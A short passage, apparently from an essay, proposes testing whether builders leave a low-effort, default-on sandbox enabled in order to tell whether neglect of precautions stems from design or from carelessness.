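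Researchers could test the disagreement between the first and third views by giving some builders a precaution that takes almost no effort, such as a sandbox that is on by default and rarely interrupts work. If most leave it on, the earlier neglect was largely a design problem, as it seems to have been with the doctors. If many switch it off even for work on live systems, the case that builders are careless becomes much stronger.
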